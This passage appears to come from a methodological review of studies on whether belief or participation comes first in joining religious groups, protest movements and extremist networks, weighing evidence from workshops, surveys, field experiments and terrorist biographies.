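Even this study relied on memory for the newcomers' earlier lives, which they described to the researcher while learning the association's teachings. Eight months after first meeting the leader, one woman said she had learned that things in her life happened for a reason, which the leader had told the newcomers at the opening session. The published account also describes another woman as dropping out in confusion and later counts her as one of the two converts, without explaining how both could be true. The study covered only five people, so this doubtful case makes a large difference to its results.

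Workshops let a researcher follow more people and include those who do not join. Marc Galanter tested people at several points during the Unification Church's 21-day workshop programme. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he reports that 71 per cent left after the first two days. The 29 per cent who continued felt closer to the group and accepted its creed more than those who left. The 9 per cent who eventually joined had weaker ties to people outside the group than the later dropouts did, but they felt no closer to the group and believed its creed no more strongly.

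For every nine people who joined, about 20 others stayed beyond the first two days and believed as much as the joiners, but went home. A researcher who interviewed only the joiners would probably have concluded that belief led them to join. Comparing the two groups suggests that belief alone was not enough to make people join.

Galanter's workshop study does not settle whether closeness to members or belief came first, since the people who continued after two days had more of both. Greil and Rudy describe the joiners as having a stronger need to belong, which sounds like a lasting trait. But Galanter's own summary refers to feelings towards the group, which the workshop could have produced in two days.

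Greil and Rudy add that Galanter's participants scored lower on a scale of well-being than matched people outside the church. They knew of no other study that had measured tension during conversion instead of asking about it later. Lofland and Stark may therefore have been partly right about strain. But most of these participants never joined, so the low scores may reflect who comes to a workshop more than who converts.

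Eileen Barker studied the same church in Britain. In a later account (Barker 2011), she describes giving questionnaires to members and control groups, interviewing a random sample at length and living in the church's centres. BRIN, a database of British religious statistics, lists data she collected in 1978 and 1979 from 224 members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend one. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she reports that of 1,000 people who agreed to attend one of the church's overnight programmes in 1979, 90 per cent had no further involvement. Eight per cent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 per cent were still members two years later.

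A short stay among believers therefore seldom led to lasting membership. Some of her data come from people who were already members, and in those data conversion may have caused some of the differences she found between joiners and other attenders. The applicants are especially useful because a researcher who could match their answers to later membership records would know what joiners had thought before their first workshop.

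### Surveys and experiments

Someone who applies to a workshop has already met the group or heard of it. A panel survey can start earlier, with people who may never have heard of it. Suppose a university asks its students every October about their friends and beliefs. If, among students who do not accept a movement's doctrine, 12 per cent of those with a friend in the movement come to accept it within a year, compared with 2 per cent of those without one, this would suggest that friends lead people to the doctrine.

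The same survey might find that 30 per cent of the students who accept the doctrine but have no friend in the movement make one within the year, compared with 5 per cent of those who start with neither. Belief would then also seem to lead to friendships in the movement. A single average order would hide that students were following both routes.

Panels include few recruits because few people join unusual groups. If one student in 500 joined the movement each year, a panel of 10,000 would produce only about 60 recruits in three years. Surveys can also be too far apart to show which change came first. A student who befriended a member in November and believed by March would report both changes in the same survey the following October. Even a panel with enough recruits and frequent surveys could not rule out every other cause, because students who befriend members may already have been changing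 in ways the survey did not ask about.

Random assignment deals with such differences. Nobody could ethically assign people to a sect, but chance can decide who gets an opportunity to take part in a practice, as in Pakistan's visa lottery for pilgrims and an experiment that paid randomly chosen students to attend a protest in Hong Kong. Some universities also assign roommates at random, which gives students a social tie by chance.

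Imagine a meditation group that invites 500 of 1,000 willing volunteers at random. Of the 500 people it invites, 100 attend, and 25 of the others find their own way there. A year later, 60 of the invited people believe the group's doctrine, compared with 45 of the others. The invitation raised attendance from 5 to 20 per cent and belief from 9 to 12 per cent. If it affected belief only by getting people to attend, the estimated effect of attending is

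(12 − 9)/(20 − 5) = 0.2,

or 20 percentage points. This estimate applies to people who attended because of the invitation and would otherwise have stayed away. It does not cover those who would have come anyway, who probably include the keenest future converts.

Attending would also bring people into contact with members, so the result would not show whether the meditation or the contact had changed their minds. To separate the two, the researchers could ask another randomly chosen set of volunteers to meditate at home alone. If these volunteers came to believe nearly as often as those who attended, the meditation would probably explain most of the change. But in either case the researchers would have made the practice come first. To find out how often practice leads to belief when nobody arranges it, they would still have to follow ordinary recruits as they join.

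## Joining a protest movement before holding its views

The best-known evidence that activists act before they believe comes from interviews about the past. For *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008), Munson collected life histories from 82 anti-abortion activists in and around Minneapolis and St Paul, Oklahoma City, Boston and Charleston. He also studied people of similar background who had not become activists. Some research on other protest movements avoids relying on activists' memories. In one movement, volunteers described their views and friendships in writing before anyone knew who would take part. In another, researchers offered randomly chosen students a paid task at a march.

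### From a first event to a conviction

In *The Accidental Activists*, a review of the book, Shields writes that only 13 per cent of the activists, or about 11 of 82, were "self-starters", whose strong moral convictions had led them to contact an organization themselves. Most of the others had come across the movement in their ordinary lives.

In Munson's account, people usually meet the movement through someone they know, at a turning point in their lives, and then take part in a first activity. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Actions > Awareness*, a summary written for climate campaigners, lists finishing school or college, moving to a new city, starting a family and retiring as turning points. Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization* reports that many people went to their first rally or protest with friends, neighbours, roommates or relatives, hardly knowing what it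 was about or how they felt about abortion. One woman first attended a legislative hearing because a doctor she trusted urged her to. Some of these people then became regular participants. They began to develop firm views only after that first experience, although outsiders assume those views had brought them there.

The published figures on activists' earlier beliefs measure different things. Munson told Lehigh University that almost one in four had held pro-choice beliefs at some point before joining. This would include a woman who supported legal abortion at 20, changed her mind at 30 and joined the movement at 40, after she already shared its view. Shields makes the stronger claim that about half the sample were still ambivalent or pro-choice before they took part. Climate Advocacy Lab reports that 23 per cent were pro-choice and 20 per cent undecided at the time of their first event.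 The total of 43 per cent is close enough to Shields's "half" to suggest that many did start without the movement's view.

All these figures depend on activists' memories, and they leave out everyone who went to one rally with a friend and never came back. The interviews can therefore show that many committed activists began without conviction, but not how often a first event leads people to conviction.

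They also do not show that prior belief makes little difference to who joins. Suppose that 20 per cent of adults firmly opposed abortion before any contact with the movement, and that these people made up 57 per cent of later activists. They would have been about five times as likely as other adults to become activists, even though 43 per cent of activists had started without that belief.

In *U.S. Abortion Politics*, Friedman reports Munson's observation that tens of millions of Americans are devout and politically conservative, but only a very small fraction of them will ever protest against abortion. Munson argues that something besides belief must explain why those few do, and that it is mainly their contact with the movement. Belief could still have a large effect, since it can make activism much more likely while leaving it rare.

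### Activists who found religion later

Shields quotes Munson's finding that one in five of the American anti-abortion activists found their faith when they joined the movement or afterwards, although people often assume that religion leads Americans to join. A survey of current activists would count these converts as religious, and a researcher could easily mistake their faith for the reason they joined.

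The best-known example of such a change is Bernard Nathanson, a doctor and atheist who helped found NARAL, a leading American abortion-rights organization. He began campaigning against abortion years before he became a Catholic. But he said ultrasound images had helped change his mind about abortion, and his new view seems to have come before his activism.

Activists also gave different reasons for the same work. Some spoke of civil rights, racism and protecting the weak, and others of personal responsibility, sexual behaviour or the will of God. Munson thinks these ideas fit together uneasily. Shields disagrees, pointing out that the campaign against slavery also combined religious fervour with liberal reform. The variety does not show whether joining or belief came first. People may have joined through friends and picked up whatever justification was common around them, or they may equally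 have arrived with different convictions that all condemned abortion.

### Who went to Mississippi

In the summer of 1964, civil rights organizations brought hundreds of college students, most of them white and from the North, to Mississippi to help black residents register to vote. The project became known as Freedom Summer. Near its start, Ku Klux Klan members murdered three civil rights workers, James Chaney, Andrew Goodman and Michael Schwerner.

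Applicants to the project had filled in detailed forms, and some who were accepted did not go. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam used the forms to compare 720 people who went with 241 who withdrew. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other participants. The two groups differed little in their convictions. McAdam writes in a later book, quoted in Milan's *Activism and social linkages*, that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed" to the project than those who stayed away.

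The applicants filled out these forms before the summer, so events in Mississippi could not have affected what they wrote about their views or friends. Applicants had a reason to sound committed, but this was equally true of those who went and those who later withdrew.

The forms cannot show belief forming where there was none, however, because everyone who filled one in had already volunteered for the cause. Suppose that only students who strongly supported civil rights applied, that 2 per cent of them did so, and that three quarters of the applicants went, however strong their views. Everyone who went would then have already held the belief, even though they believed no more strongly than those who withdrew.

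In McAdam's model of high-risk activism, strong identification with a movement's values makes a person willing to take part, and earlier activism and ties to other activists then draw them in. He therefore puts conviction before participation in the Mississippi project. Most of Munson's activists faced a much smaller decision at first. A person might well spend an afternoon at a hearing to please a doctor, but few people would risk their lives in Mississippi for that reason.

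The volunteers' earlier activism may still have begun the way Munson describes. A student could have joined a picket because her roommate was going, come to care about civil rights there, and applied to volunteer in Mississippi a year later. Her application would list the picket but not what she had thought before it.

McAdam also followed up 330 of the applicants about two decades later, 212 who had gone and 118 who had not. According to Kirkus Reviews, he concluded that the events of the summer had "resocialized and radicalized the volunteers". If so, taking part made people who already supported civil rights more radical. But those who went already had more activist friends and more protest experience than those who did not, which might have moved them to the left even if they had stayed home.

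### Students paid to count a crowd

Random assignment avoids this problem. People in Hong Kong marched every 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China in 1997, and the marches had become part of a campaign for political rights. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues used the 2017 march for an experiment with undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They offered randomly chosen students HK$350 (about US$45) to upload information that would help estimate the size of the crowd. The task took about five minutes but had to be done at the march.

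The researchers paid for this task rather than for attendance because people who would march for a direct payment might be quite unlike ordinary protesters. They also offered some other students a similar sum to report on crowding in metro stations the following weekend. These students behaved almost exactly like those who received no offer, so the money itself probably had little effect on later protest. The researchers therefore combined the two groups into one comparison group.

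Among the 849 students who completed every survey, 1.2 per cent of the comparison group said they had marched in 2017. The offer raised attendance by 10.6 percentage points. Nobody received such an offer in 2018, when 2.5 per cent of the comparison group marched, but attendance was still 5 points higher among students who had received one the year before. If the offer affected the second march only by getting people to the first, the effect of attending once was

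5.0/10.6 = 0.47,

or 47 percentage points. In other words, nearly half of the students who marched in 2017 only because of the offer marched again a year later without payment, although they would not otherwise have done so.

The researchers also tested whether it mattered how many of a student's peers had received the offer. They divided the students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year of study, and randomly varied the share of each group's survey participants who were offered the task. The table shows how much the offer changed attendance and friendships, in percentage points, compared with other students in the same groups.

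| Students in the group who received the offer | Marched in 2017 | Marched in 2018 | Made new or closer friendships with politically active people |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one | +13.3 | −3.3 | −3.6 |
| About half | +10.5 | +2.9 | +3.7 |
| About three quarters | +10.5 | +8.4 | +2.2 |

In 2017 the offer worked about equally well whether or not a student's coursemates had received it too. A year later, students who had received the offer were more likely to march again if many of their coursemates had also received it. Students in the same groups who had not received it were no more likely to march than other students without an offer. This suggests that marching together mattered, and that having friends who had marched was not enough. The friendships students reported only partly fit this explanation, because they increased slightly more in groups where half had received the offer than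 in those where three quarters had, while attendance increased more in the three-quarters groups. The researchers asked about friendships only after the second march, so some of the friendships may have formed there.

The evidence about coursemates is also weaker than the evidence that marching once leads to marching again. In the groups where at most one student received the offer, only about 20 students received it in total. Chance could also explain the difference in 2018 between the half and three-quarters groups. Still, friends could plausibly have helped by settling where to meet and making it awkward to stay at home. Among students who received the offer in the three-quarters groups and said before the second march that they planned to go, over 40 per cent went, the highest rate in the study.

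### Whether marching changed the students' politics

Bursztyn and colleagues measured both political preferences, such as support for democracy, and beliefs about Hong Kong's political future. Just after the first march, students who had received the offer were 0.13 standard deviations more antiauthoritarian in their preferences than the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. By June 2018 the difference was 0.09, with a wide margin of error. Beliefs about the political future hardly differed at either time.

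In the abstract of an earlier draft, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) wrote that marching again was not accompanied by any change in political beliefs and preferences. In the published paper, they report no compelling evidence that changed views explain why students marched again, but they do not rule this out.

The more cautious wording is right, because the offer brought only about one student in ten to the march. If marching had shifted those students' views by half a standard deviation, a substantial change, the average among everyone who received the offer would have moved by only about 0.05 standard deviations. The standard error of the 2018 estimate was 0.09, so the study would probably have missed such a change. The experiment is good evidence that protesting once can lead a person to protest again, but it gives little information about whether protesting changes their beliefs.

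Many of the students also already had some sympathy for the movement. About 45 per cent of those surveyed had joined the mass protests of 2014, and the students who marched because of the offer looked much like those who had protested before. Like the Freedom Summer applicants, most of the students studied did not start out indifferent or opposed.

### Rain and admission scores

Other researchers have studied cases where something close to chance affected who took part. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues used the weather on 15 April 2009, when the Tea Party, an American conservative movement, held rallies across the country. Rain kept people away in some places. Where it stayed dry, the movement grew stronger, public support for its positions rose and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections. The weather had nothing to do with local opinion,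 so larger rallies probably caused these changes. But the study measured opinion across whole areas, so it doesn't show whether people who went to the rallies became more conservative or kept their views and persuaded their neighbours.

A study of Teach For America measures individual beliefs more directly. The programme places new graduates in schools in poor communities for two years. Applicants need a high enough selection score, and those just above the threshold should be very similar to those just below it. In *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* (2018), Cecilia Hyunjung Mo and Katharine Conn used a survey of more than 32,000 applicants to compare those on either side of the threshold. They found that taking part moved the beliefs of advantaged Americans closer to those of disadvantaged Americans. Like the Freedom Summer volunteers, the participants had chosen to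 apply, but this comparison does not depend on who decided to withdraw. The finding supports the idea that participation can change political beliefs, though two years of teaching is a much larger experience than a march.

McAdam studied Teach For America too and was less impressed. Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach for America* describes a talk in which he said that most of the higher attitude scores came from graduates who had stayed involved with the programme. He suspected that it had kept teaching them its goals and beliefs. If he is right, a new outlook may depend on continued contact with the people who share it. But the graduates who stayed involved may have been the ones the programme had already persuaded.

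### When a shock comes first

Some people join a movement because of something they have seen or read, without knowing anyone in it. James Jasper and Jane Poulsen, in *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (1995), call such an experience a moral shock. A moral shock outrages people enough that they want to act, and it is most effective when a powerful image or phrase conveys it. Jasper and Poulsen argue that research on social networks had given this route too little attention.

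One survey compared 273 people protesting against nuclear power at Diablo Canyon, California, in 1984 with 300 protesting against animal experiments in New York and Berkeley in 1988, according to a list of protest surveys in Walgrave and Verhulst's *Selection and response bias* (2011). The animal rights protesters were less likely than the anti-nuclear protesters to give family, friends or earlier activism as reasons for taking part. They had often joined in direct response to pictures and descriptions of animal suffering.

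This is good evidence that movements differ in how they recruit, but it does not show what convinced any particular protester. Someone who joined with a friend may remember being moved by the photograph and forget the friend's influence. Walgrave and Verhulst could not give a response rate for the survey, so its respondents may not have been typical even of the people at those protests.

In *A Month of Vegan Research*, the sociologist Corey Lee Wrenn (2013) recalls growing up in a rural Appalachian town where she knew no vegans. At 13 she was watching a cooking programme with her mother when the presenter visited a butcher's shop with pigs' heads hanging from the ceiling. She became a vegetarian on the spot. Soon afterwards she wrote to PETA, an animal rights organization, which sent her more shocking material, and she decided to become a vegan once she left home. By her account, she had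 no tie to the movement and no habit of avoiding meat before she became convinced.

Wrenn does not think most people become vegans this way. In the same essay, she says that most know other vegans beforehand. In her review of the research, *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy* (2013), she also argues that shocks have limited value when the public hears so much about better animal welfare and "happy meat". This is presumably because a shocked viewer can switch to meat labelled as more humane.

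A shock can also lead someone who already agrees with a movement to start working for it. WORLD's *Moving pro-lifers from apathy to action* describes a man named Patchen who began volunteering with an anti-abortion organization after a death made him face "the concrete reality of fetal development". The article presents him as typical of many people who call themselves pro-life but stay uninvolved until something affects them personally.

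Munson's self-starters are the activists in his sample who most resemble Jasper and Poulsen's strangers, because conviction led them to approach the movement. Other activists may also have believed first. If 43 per cent of the sample were pro-choice or undecided at their first event, the other 57 per cent presumably opposed abortion already. Even if that group included every self-starter, it would leave 44 per cent of the sample who already agreed with the movement but came to their first event through a friend, a relative or a chance encounter.

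## Joining an extremist group: friends, action and ideology

Most of Munson's anti-abortion activists risked very little at their first event, whereas someone who joins a terrorist group risks prison or death. Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, argued in *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004) that even among jihadists, friendships usually came before commitment to the ideology.

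### Friends before doctrine

Sageman collected biographies of 172 men in what he called the global Salafi jihad, meaning al-Qaeda and its allied groups, mostly from trial records and press reports. He had enough information about how 150 of them joined. Existing friendships had played an important part for 68 per cent of these men, and kinship for about a fifth at most. Even if none of the other 22 men had joined through friends, the share for friendship would still be 59 per cent of the full sample.

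Some of these men had a friend who was already in the jihad. Others became friends before any of them belonged to it, and later joined together. One such group was the Hamburg students, who included three of the four pilots in the attacks of 11 September 2001. They met largely through mosques and prayer, spent more and more time together, and left for Afghanistan in late 1999. They were friends before they joined al-Qaeda, but a shared interest in religion had helped bring them together.

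Like the Nichiren Shoshu testimonies, the figures leave out the friends and brothers who did not join, so they do not show how much having a friend in the jihad raised a man's chance of joining.

The American sociologist Kathleen Blee found a similar order in a very different movement. For *Inside Organized Racism* (2002), she collected life histories from 34 women in the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi groups and similar organizations. Many met the movement through people they knew and learned its doctrine from them afterwards. Blee distinguished this doctrine, which alleges conspiracies against the white race, from the everyday prejudice that many white Americans share. A recruit could have held that prejudice long before she joined.

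The women themselves often described instead a single shocking event, such as an assault or an accident, that they said had opened their eyes to the truth about race. When Blee compared these stories with the rest of their lives, she found a slower drift into the movement, and the event seemed to have acquired its racial meaning later. Some women also privately rejected parts of the doctrine while they remained active. Her evidence is better than a list of stated motives because she asked about whole lives and looked for such mismatches, but it still depends on what members remembered.

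### Love and small steps

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe several ways into political violence in *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (2008) and their book *Friction* (2011). One is love for someone who is already involved. Their cases include Sophia Perovskaya, a Russian revolutionary who at first had doubts about terrorism. In their account, her love for Andrei Zhelyabov, a leader of the terrorist group People's Will, helped draw her in. After the police arrested him in 1881, she directed the bombers who killed Tsar Alexander II.

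Perovskaya had been a radical for years by then, so love can't explain why she wanted a revolution, though it may explain why she turned to violence.

Another mechanism is gradual escalation, which McCauley and Moskalenko call the slippery slope. Adrian Michailov mixed with radicals as a student in Moscow in the 1870s and later went to live among the peasants to spread the radicals' ideas. In 1878 he drove the carriage in which two comrades escaped after killing the head of the Tsar's political police. McCauley and Moskalenko compare such careers to Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks, increasing by 15 volts at a time. Each step is only slightly worse than the last, and anyone who refuses the next one has to ask why the previous one was acceptable.

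On this account, people adopt new reasons to justify what they have already done. This is a form of dissonance reduction, so the doubts about the laboratory evidence apply here too. The slope could also work without dissonance reduction. Michailov's new companions and duties might have changed his opinions through ordinary learning, or he might have held them from the start and lacked only the opportunity to act on them.

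McCauley and Moskalenko later separated opinion from action altogether. Their fullest account, *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), describes a pyramid for each. The opinion pyramid runs from people who don't care about a cause, through sympathizers and those who justify violence, to the few who feel a personal duty to take part in it. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and those who break the law, to terrorists. A person can be high on one and low on the other. Someone might think bombings are justified but do nothing, or hide a gun for her brother without caring about his politics.

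McCauley and Moskalenko use two pyramids because a single scale would make action look like the result of more extreme opinion, although some people act before they have such opinions. The two-pyramid model does not specify whether opinion or action comes first. McCauley and Moskalenko's cases show that love and small steps can lead people into violence, but not how often this happens.

### Recruits who studied first

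Al-Muhajiroun was a British group that called for an Islamic state in Britain and everywhere else. The American political scientist Quintan Wiktorowicz interviewed its leaders and activists for *Radical Islam Rising* (2005) and found that many had thought hard before committing. They had often attended the lessons of several Islamic groups and compared the teachers' knowledge and arguments. They chose al-Muhajiroun because they judged that its founder, Omar Bakri Mohammed, understood Islam better than his rivals.

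Belief then had its own effect on what members did. They gave up much of their free time, quarrelled with their families and risked arrest, for little worldly reward. Wiktorowicz attributes this to what they learned in the lessons. If God commands Muslims to work for an Islamic state and will judge them by whether they did, activism is in a believer's own interest. Someone who came only for company could have found it in an ordinary mosque with much less sacrifice.

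But social contact came before these lessons. Friends or family brought some recruits, and others had met activists at a stall or a public talk. Wiktorowicz also thought that people usually became open to new religious ideas after a personal or political crisis, such as a death or an experience of racism. The order was therefore often contact, study, belief and then risky activism. Michael Kenney, who studied the group and its successors for *The Islamic State in Britain* (2018), gave more weight to what activists learned by preaching in the street beside experienced members.

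Al-Muhajiroun's members also had a reason to stress their studies, because the group taught that a Muslim should follow the strongest religious evidence.

Lorne Dawson, a Canadian sociologist of religion, thinks researchers are too quick to explain away the religious reasons extremists give for joining. *Talking to Foreign Fighters* (2017), which he wrote with Amarnath Amarasingam, reports interviews with 20 foreign fighters in Syria and Iraq, who explained their choice mainly in religious and moral terms. Dawson objects that scholars often believe a jihadist who complains about Western foreign policy but treat his talk of God as a cover for something else, without evidence to justify the difference. He also rejects the argument that jihadists who know little theology cannot have religious motives, since a new convert may know very little about Islam and still be willing to die for it. Both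 objections seem methodologically sound, but they do not settle whether ideology came first, because the fighters gave their reasons after they had joined.

### Revolt first or doctrine first

Two French scholars, Olivier Roy and Gilles Kepel, have argued publicly for years about whether ideology comes first. Roy holds that young people first revolt against society and then find a language and a cause in jihadism. He calls this the Islamization of radicalism. In *Jihad and Death* (2017), he draws on the biographies of about 100 people who took part in jihadist terrorism in France or left France to fight. Many had a record of petty crime, few had spent years in a religious community, and they often turned to religion only shortly before they turned to violence. Roy thinks some of them would have joined the far left in an earlier generation.

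In *Terror in France* (2017), Kepel puts doctrine first. He describes how Salafism, a strict form of Islam, spread through poor French suburbs and prisons and encouraged Muslims to break with the society around them. In 2005 the jihadist strategist Abu Musab al-Suri published a call for small, independent attacks in Europe. Kepel argues that these ideas turned existing discontent into jihadist violence, and that explanations that treat them as added later miss its cause.

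A late conversion is compatible with both Roy's and Kepel's accounts. A petty criminal who becomes devout in March and plans an attack in June fits Roy's view, but Kepel can reply that the man would have remained a petty criminal if nobody had taught him the doctrine.

Comparing places would help more. Suppose two sets of French towns had the same poverty, crime and unemployment, but Salafi preachers had settled in only one set. Suppose the towns with preachers produced ten jihadists per 100,000 young men, and the others produced two. Kepel would expect such a gap, but Roy could accept it too if the towns without preachers also produced eight violent extremists of other kinds per 100,000. If those towns produced no other violent extremists, the doctrine would seem to have created violence, rather than only giving a jihadist form to violence that would have happened anyway. Researchers would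 still have to check that the preachers had not chosen towns where young men were already angry.

### Dating the steps of American jihadists

Another approach is to date each change in the same person's life. The political scientist Jytte Klausen leads a project at Brandeis University that has tried to do this for American jihadist offenders. *Toward a Behavioral Model of “Homegrown” Radicalization Trajectories* (Klausen, Campion and colleagues, 2015) sets out 24 behavioural cues, such as seeking a new religious authority, growing a beard for religious reasons or saying that one wants to fight. Coders searched court documents, the offenders' online posts and press interviews for the date each cue first appeared, and marked each date as exact, accurate to within a month or accurate to within three months.

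The first paper covers 68 offenders, and three of their biographies show how much the order can vary. Najibullah Zazi, a coffee vendor in New York, became close to two former schoolmates in the autumn of 2006. Around then, one of them gave him recordings of two radical preachers, and the three listened to such sermons together. Zazi grew a beard and began to dress differently more than a year later, in January 2008. That April, the three friends vowed to go to Afghanistan to fight. Al-Qaeda trained Zazi and sent him home to bomb the New York subway.

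Shelton Bell, a teenager in Florida, found extremist doctrine before he created his own circle of extremists. He said he converted to Islam in 2010 after reading a few chapters of the Qur'an. He watched nearly all the online videos of the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki and began to speak of waging jihad in May 2012. He then gathered other young people from his mosque and started to train with three accomplices. However, the person who gave him the Qur'an later became an accomplice.

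Mohamed Mohamud, a student in Oregon, had no such circle. In 2009 he exchanged over a hundred emails with Samir Khan, who published al-Qaeda propaganda, and wrote for Khan's magazine. At college he drank and played video games, and reminded himself in his diary to show "no signs of extremism". The accomplices he eventually found were undercover FBI agents, who gave him a fake bomb. In his case practice did not lead to belief, since he acted like an ordinary student to hide what he believed.

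Klausen (2016) extended the work to 135 offenders in *A Behavioral Study of the Radicalization Trajectories*. The table gives the main sequences. Its rows overlap because one person can fit several.

| Order of first recorded dates | Offenders (of 135) |
|---|---|
| Early searching, disillusionment or personal trouble, then extremist peers, then a stated wish to act | 63 (47%) |
| A stated wish to act, then extremist peers | 12 (9%) |
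| Early searching, disillusionment or personal trouble, then outward changes such as dress, then a stated wish to act | 49 (36%) |
| Outward changes, preaching or withdrawal from school or work, then extremist peers, then a stated wish to act | 46 (34%) |

Klausen concludes that peers matter more than any other factor in advancing radicalization, and writes in her summary that time with extremist peers "nearly always" came before public talk of action. Peers came first in 63 of the 75 timelines in the first two rows, or 84 per cent. But the other 60 offenders fit neither row, so the peers-first sequence describes just under half of the sample.

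Many of these offenders took an interest in the doctrine before they made extremist friends, and expressed a wish for violence only after that. The most common first sign in the sequence was an effort to find a new religious authority, by attending a new place of worship or corresponding with a radical cleric. This came first in nearly a quarter of all 135 cases, and a search for jihadist literature or similar information came first in about as many. The order is close to what Wiktorowicz found in Britain, although people who look for a doctrine don't necessarily believe it yet.

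A wish to act may also appear late in the records because it is recorded only after someone hears it. A man who spends an evening with four extremists has four possible witnesses, one of whom may be an informant. If he had the same wish a year earlier, when he was alone, nobody would have written it down. This could produce part of the peers-first pattern even if his friends had no influence on what he wanted.

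The two rounds of coding also disagree. In the first paper, immersion among extremist peers appeared at the expected point in only about 60 per cent of cases, and earlier in the rest. In the later report, it appeared at the expected point for 90 of the 93 offenders who showed it. If the later sample of 135 includes the original 68, as seems likely, new cases alone can hardly explain the change, because three exceptions could be 40 per cent of the original cases only if fewer than eight of the 68 had shown immersion. The coders must have dated or classified some of the original cases differently, which suggests that the order depends partly on their definitions.

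In the report, offenders who began to radicalize before 2010 typically took about 64 months to go from their first interest in jihadism to an arrest, a death or a journey abroad to join a group. Those who began in 2010 or later typically took under 19 months. Social media and the Islamic State's willingness to accept almost anyone may have shortened the process, but the comparison exaggerates the change, perhaps considerably, because the data end in 2015. Nobody in the later group could have taken more than about six years, and someone who became interested in 2012 and acted in 2019 could not appear in the sample.

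Klausen also uses her data against Roy. Only eight of the 135 offenders showed no sign of converting, seeking religious guidance, changing their way of life or preaching, and all eight had poorly documented early lives. She infers that people do not become jihadist terrorists without embracing the religion. This is good evidence that religion was present, but Roy does not deny that his rebels take it up. He claims that revolt comes first, and a count of who ever showed religious behaviour cannot test that. Klausen accepts that religion and extremism may have developed together. Her data also slightly support Roy, since disillusionment with politics, religion or Western society was the most frequent first sign, though coders found it at some point in only 57 of the biographies.

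### What the records leave out

Court records contain much more about what prosecutors need to prove, such as purchases, journeys and meetings with accomplices, than about legal behaviour. Klausen notes that preaching often goes unmentioned because the American constitution protects it, and that an argument at a mosque may go unreported because it isn't a crime. Years of reading and private conviction can therefore leave fewer traces in the records than one weekend at a shooting range with friends. Defendants may also play down their ideology. But court records can also overstate it, because a prosecutor who wants to prove intent has good reason to show the jury every extremist video on a defendant's laptop, whether or not the defendant took it seriously.

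Researchers also have to decide how to record a behaviour when they find no information about it. Klausen's team assumed that it had not occurred, according to *How Radicalization to Terrorism Occurs in the United States* (Smith, 2018), a review of four research projects for the US National Institute of Justice. Under that rule, 93 of the 135 offenders, or 69 per cent, had immersed themselves among extremist peers. If, for example, the team had found no information about this for 20 of the other 42, the share among those with information would be 93 of 115, or 81 per cent.

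START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, used the opposite rule and left out people it had no information on. It found that belonging to a close, exclusive clique had contributed to radicalization in about 42 per cent of its cases. The two figures are hard to compare, because START also included far-right, far-left and single-issue extremists and asked a different question. In a smaller part of the same project, researchers traced the lives of 15 extremists in detail. Close personal relationships had introduced four of them to an extremist group or its ideas. Six had been looking for an identity, three had turned to extremists after a trauma, and two fitted none of the proposed paths.

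Smith adds that only one analysis she reviews compared people who engaged in terrorism with people who did not, so the other findings cannot show what causes terrorism.

### Schooling and ties in six terrorist cells

*Edges of Radicalization* (Helfstein, 2012), a study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, tested the idea that people who already lean towards an ideology need less encouragement from friends. It used data on the members of six terrorist cells, one behind the 2004 Madrid train bombings and five from Southeast Asia. The data recorded who knew whom at different times, which is rare in terrorism research.

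He measured a person's leaning by the school they had attended, giving 0 for a secular school, 1 for a religious one, 2 for a madrassa and 3 for a radical madrassa. He measured ties by closeness, which is high when a person can reach everyone else in the network through few intermediaries, and took the value from the time the person first joined the main group. With E for the school score, his fitted equation is

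closeness = 11.61 − 6.55E + 2.15E².

This gives about 11.6 for secular schools, 7.2 for religious schools, 7.1 for madrassas and 11.3 for radical madrassas. People at both ends of the scale had close ties to the group when they joined, while those in the middle had weaker ones. Helfstein concludes that social relationships matter as much for people who lean strongly towards the ideology as for those who hardly lean towards it at all.

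The U-shape is interesting, but schooling is a poor measure of belief, because two boys can sit through the same lessons and form opposite opinions. Pupils at a radical madrassa also make friends there. In Southeast Asia, members of the jihadist network Jemaah Islamiyah had often studied at the same few schools, so a high score on this measure may reflect friendships with classmates as much as belief. The strong ties of former madrassa pupils therefore cannot show that believers still needed friends to persuade them.

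Helfstein also found that the rate at which members made new ties rose after they joined the group, to about two and a half a year, and then fell. He takes the peak to be the period in which people accept a violent doctrine. But the data show only how long each person had been in the network, not when they accepted the doctrine. Newcomers to a choir or an office might well follow the same pattern, meeting a few people at first, then many, then fewer once they know most of the group.

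### Radicalizing alone or online

If friends had to come first, nobody could radicalize alone, so Helfstein looked for people who had, among 80 jihadist plots and attacks in the United States between 1993 and 2010. Forty-five were the work of one person acting alone, but many of these people had trained abroad or belonged to a group earlier. He excluded them, along with cases in which the supposed comrades were undercover agents, which left 13 cases. Three concerned the Arab-Israeli conflict more than al-Qaeda's cause, and six involved mental illness or isolation. In another three, the authorities caught people who were trying to contact extremists. The last case was that of Nidal Hasan, who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009 and had written to al-Awlaki beforehand.

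Helfstein sees this as evidence that social ties are central to the adoption of extremist beliefs. It does show that jihadists rarely stay alone. But someone who accepts a doctrine from videos and then looks for comrades will also end up with ties, even though belief came first. Helfstein concedes that he could not tell how radical the three who reached out were beforehand. They may be better examples of ideology leading to friends than of the reverse.

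Lone attackers of all kinds seem to follow a similar course. Smith describes a study by Mark Hamm and Ramón Spaaij of 98 American cases between 1940 and 2013. In 80 per cent of cases, the attacker had both a personal and a political grievance, usually from early on, and an affinity with extremists tended to follow. Before 11 September 2001, 63 per cent of attackers felt an affinity with a particular extremist group, compared with 42 per cent afterwards. Many attackers apparently had a general grievance before they felt drawn to a specific movement, if they ever did.

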